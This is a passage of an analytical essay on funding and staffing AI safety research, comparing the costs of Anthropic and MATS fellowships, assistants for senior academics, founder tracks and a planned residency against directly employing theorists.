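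Anthropic runs a larger, four-month programme for empirical research. It reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined the company full time to work on safety. Anthropic doesn't promise fellows a job. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received an offer.

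Each fellow receives a stipend of about $65,000 and a computing budget of about $60,000, for a total of roughly $125,000, not counting mentors' time. If 35% of fellows join Anthropic, the cost is about $360,000 per hire. That money also pays for the other fellows' research, and some of the hires would presumably have joined anyway.

Theory employers couldn't hire at that rate for long. If ARC took ten fellows a year and kept 35%, it would add three or four people a year to a team of five. The fellows it didn't hire would have spent their time on ARC's agenda, and few other organisations need people to prove results about estimates of a network's outputs.

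Better references could make these fellows easier to hire elsewhere. MATS's interviewees suggested that every mentor fill in a standard assessment of the fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence. This might take an hour or two per fellow, and could especially help theorists whose other referees are professors that employers don't know. But employers would need to know how generously each mentor rates fellows, and a theory mentor with only a few fellows a year gives them few assessments to compare.

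Some interviewees also wanted longer trials before hiring, which would suit theory better than the four-week ones that others suggested.

### Junior assistants for senior academics

The shortage of supervisors limits nearly all of these changes, and programmes for newcomers can relieve it only slowly. In the 2023 discussion *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, mattmacdermott proposed recruiting senior people directly through a "reverse MATS". A junior person who knows the alignment literature would become a research assistant to an established academic in, for example, information theory or complexity science. Together they would look for a connection between the academic's field and alignment. The assistant could point out problems that alignment researchers already know about, for instance that an AI system may not have the goal its training rewarded.

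Nora Ammann liked the direction but doubted junior assistants should be at the centre of it. She thought senior academics were unlikely to come through open applications, and that organisers would have to find them through workshops, conferences and personal contacts. She had also seen people become so absorbed in puzzles about agency that they lost the connection to AI risk.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had taken part in Refine, thought ideas would persuade academics better than money. Academics would have to see that the problem was interesting and that their own methods could make progress on it. Gietelink Oldenziel wanted people who cared about alignment and believed it needed theory, but also accepted that large language models were important.

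Dan Murfet, the expert on singular learning theory who now mentors at MATS, was the closest thing to a successful example. But mattmacdermott thought Murfet was already somewhat interested in alignment, and expected academics with no such interest to be much harder to persuade. Two years of an assistant's salary at the bottom of Timaeus's band would cost $160,000, or about four fellowships, but one new supervisor could be worth more than that to theory.

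The residency's Bridge track now covers part of this idea. It lets established academics spend up to two years redirecting their research towards AI safety, although MATS doesn't mention giving them assistants. Recruiting may also be easier than in 2023, because proofs produced by AI have led some mathematicians to reconsider their careers.

### Founding organisations and MATS's expansion

A theorist who starts a research group can create jobs for other theorists. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* reports that 10% of the programme's fellows have co-founded organisations. Some of these organisations have joined larger ones. MATS now describes Timaeus as part of Resolution and Simplex as part of Astera. This may make their researchers' jobs more secure, but it also leaves fewer separate employers hiring.

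MATS launched a track for founders in autumn 2026. Its *Founding and Field-Building* explains that there are more promising ideas than people able to manage them, and that funding is growing faster than organisations can spend it. From January, fellows will have 12 weeks to build an organisation or project with advice from experienced founders and managers, and they can apply for an extension.

The track is better suited to Amplifiers than to theorists. One stream, for example, asks for experience such as helping a start-up grow or running a fellowship. A theorist who wants to spend years on the mathematics of trust may have neither the skills nor the wish to raise money and manage staff, and might do better to find a co-founder on this track. They could then apply together for the residency's Incubation track, which accepts co-founders who don't do research and requires applicants to say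 in advance when they would stop or change direction.

Even a small group is expensive. Two theorists and a manager, at $155,000 each a year plus 30%, would cost about $1.2 million over two years, the same as 29 fellowships. None of them would have a long-term position without further funding.

MATS's expansion mostly adds training places. MATS is adding an autumn cohort and trying to fill more than 40 staff jobs within a year, which would double its team. If the extra cohort has 120 fellows at $42,000 each, it will cost about $5 million, enough to fund eight three-year posts. Most of those fellows aren't theorists, so it is fairer to count only a theory group of about 25, which costs $1.05 million. A donor who spent that much every year could instead keep five theorists employed.

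The residency would cost about as much as the extra cohort. Thirty people on the lowest salary would receive $4.65 million over a full year. Any theorists among them would get more time than any fellowship or extension allows. MATS plans to make final offers for the first intake in late December 2026.
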